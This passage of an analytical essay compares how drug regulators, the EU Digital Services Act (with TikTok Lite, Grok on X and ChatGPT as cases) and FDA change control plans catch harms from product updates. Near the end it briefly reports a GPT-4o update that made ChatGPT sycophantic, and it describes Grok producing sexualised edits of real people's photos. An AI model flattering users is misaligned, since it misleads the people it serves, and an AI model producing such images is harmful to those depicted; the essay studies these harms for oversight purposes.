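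Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after around 80 million people had taken it. The decisive evidence came from a trial testing whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That figure is a projection from observed patients rather than a count, but even a much lower number would be far more cases than any trial could have contained.

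The developer of an AI assistant has the opposite problem from a drug regulator. It knows how many people used each version and can read or classify what the assistant told them, but it seldom learns who later went to hospital or lost touch with their friends. Health authorities can link prescriptions to hospital records. No similar link exists for conversations with an assistant, and building one would raise serious privacy questions. Until someone does, the lesson of rofecoxib is that a company can't rely on complaints to reveal an increase in a common problem such as depression. It has to compare people who have the new version with similar people who don't.

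### The Digital Services Act

Companies choose their own stages and metrics, but the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires providers of "very large" online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. "Very large" means having at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Providers must carry out these assessments at least once a year and before they deploy functions that are "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

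The provider is the first to decide whether a new function meets this description. The European Commission can investigate afterwards and fine the provider up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. According to the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*, providers must send their reports to the Commission as soon as they complete them, but need not publish them until three months after they receive an independent audit. The first large platforms carried out their assessments in 2023 and the public versions were due in November 2024, so outsiders could be reading about a product that had changed many times since the assessment.

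#### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave adult users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The European Commission opened proceedings on 22 April because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction, especially for children, before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission closed the case 105 days after opening it.

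The duty worked quickly here, stopping the programme in two countries before it could reach the others. But the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments without formally deciding whether the company had broken the law, so the case set no precedent for how large an impact has to be before it is critical. The change was also easy to notice, since TikTok had released a separate app with a new rewards scheme. A new weight in the ranking formula could keep people watching just as long without anyone outside the company knowing.

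#### Grok in X

The second case concerns Grok, an AI chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could have Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or place them in sexualised positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample.

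On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation, partly to determine whether X sent it a risk assessment before deploying Grok functions that had a critical impact (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also extended an older case about how X recommends posts, which now covers X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok (PPC Land, *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*). If the Commission rules on the switch, it may clarify whether a company must also submit a risk assessment before replacing the algorithm behind an existing feature.

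Vergnolle read X's three published annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and considered its controls adequate. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. The law supports her, because it explicitly covers "related systems". X may have sent the Commission a separate assessment, but Grok's absence from the published reports shows that a provider can narrow its duty by deciding what belongs to its service.

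The Commission had not announced an outcome by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened the case. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that by then the Commission had made preliminary findings against companies 20 times under the act and had fined three: AliExpress 550 million euros, Temu 200 million and X 120 million. X's fine predates the Grok investigation and concerned other duties. Critics consider the Commission too hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to hold up in court and that it wants better services more than fines. Both can be right, but a year-long procedure cannot limit the damage from a change that spreads in a day unless the company suspends the change, as TikTok did.

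#### ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot in this stricter tier, according to Schumacher (2026) in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. The Commission treats it as a search engine because it answers users' questions, partly by searching the web. OpenAI has four months to comply, until about the end of the year, as Erkul Dayanc (2026) reports in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*. The risks OpenAI must then assess include effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being.

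ChatGPT will probably stay in this tier. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* puts ChatGPT's monthly EU users at about three and a half times the threshold. The gaming platform Roblox, with 46.6 million users, could leave the tier if it lost a few per cent of them. The Commission ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025, and the site's extra duties stopped four months later. A service with 44 million users would have no duty to assess a fault in advance, even if the fault harmed one user in 10,000, or 4,400 people.

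The duty may still not apply to changes like the GPT-4o update. OpenAI would have to regard a retrained model as a new function, although only ChatGPT's manner changes and its features stay the same, and it would have to consider a critical impact likely. In April 2025 it expected the update to be fairly subtle. The duty to look for harm thus depends on the company's own forecast, and a wrong forecast was one of the reasons OpenAI released the update. The annual assessment offers some protection because it covers the whole service, including the effects of changes that seemed too small to assess separately, but it could come months after the damage.

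### Change control plans for medical devices

The FDA normally requires the maker of an approved medical device to get new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The maker decides whether a change is that significant and records its reasons, which inspectors can check. This is awkward for makers of AI devices, who may want to retrain their devices often and would have to apply each time.

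In 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan should have three parts. The first describes each change the maker intends to make. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, including the performance the retrained model must reach. The third covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. If a later change follows the plan, the maker can release it without applying again.

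Suppose a company sells a program that detects broken wrists on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 95 per cent of the fractures in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. If the company wants the program to detect broken hips as well, it has to go back to the FDA. The FDA sets the limits, and the company decides whether a change stays within them. The company has less room for wishful thinking than under the European rule, because it has to compare a test result with a number it can't alter.

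However, the plan can miss harms that its tests don't measure. The program might find 96 per cent of fractures in the test images and still make hospitals less safe, if doctors trusted the new version more and looked less carefully for the fractures it missed. To detect this, the plan would have to measure how well doctors and the program perform together. FDA approval also applies only to products that their makers intend for medical use, so it generally doesn't cover a general assistant, even if people ask it about their wrists.

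A similar plan for such an assistant would be much harder to write. A fracture detector has one task, and its maker can name the measure that must stay above the limit. OpenAI could not have set a limit for sycophancy in April 2025, because none of its launch tests measured it. It could set one now, but not for harms that nobody has yet thought to measure.
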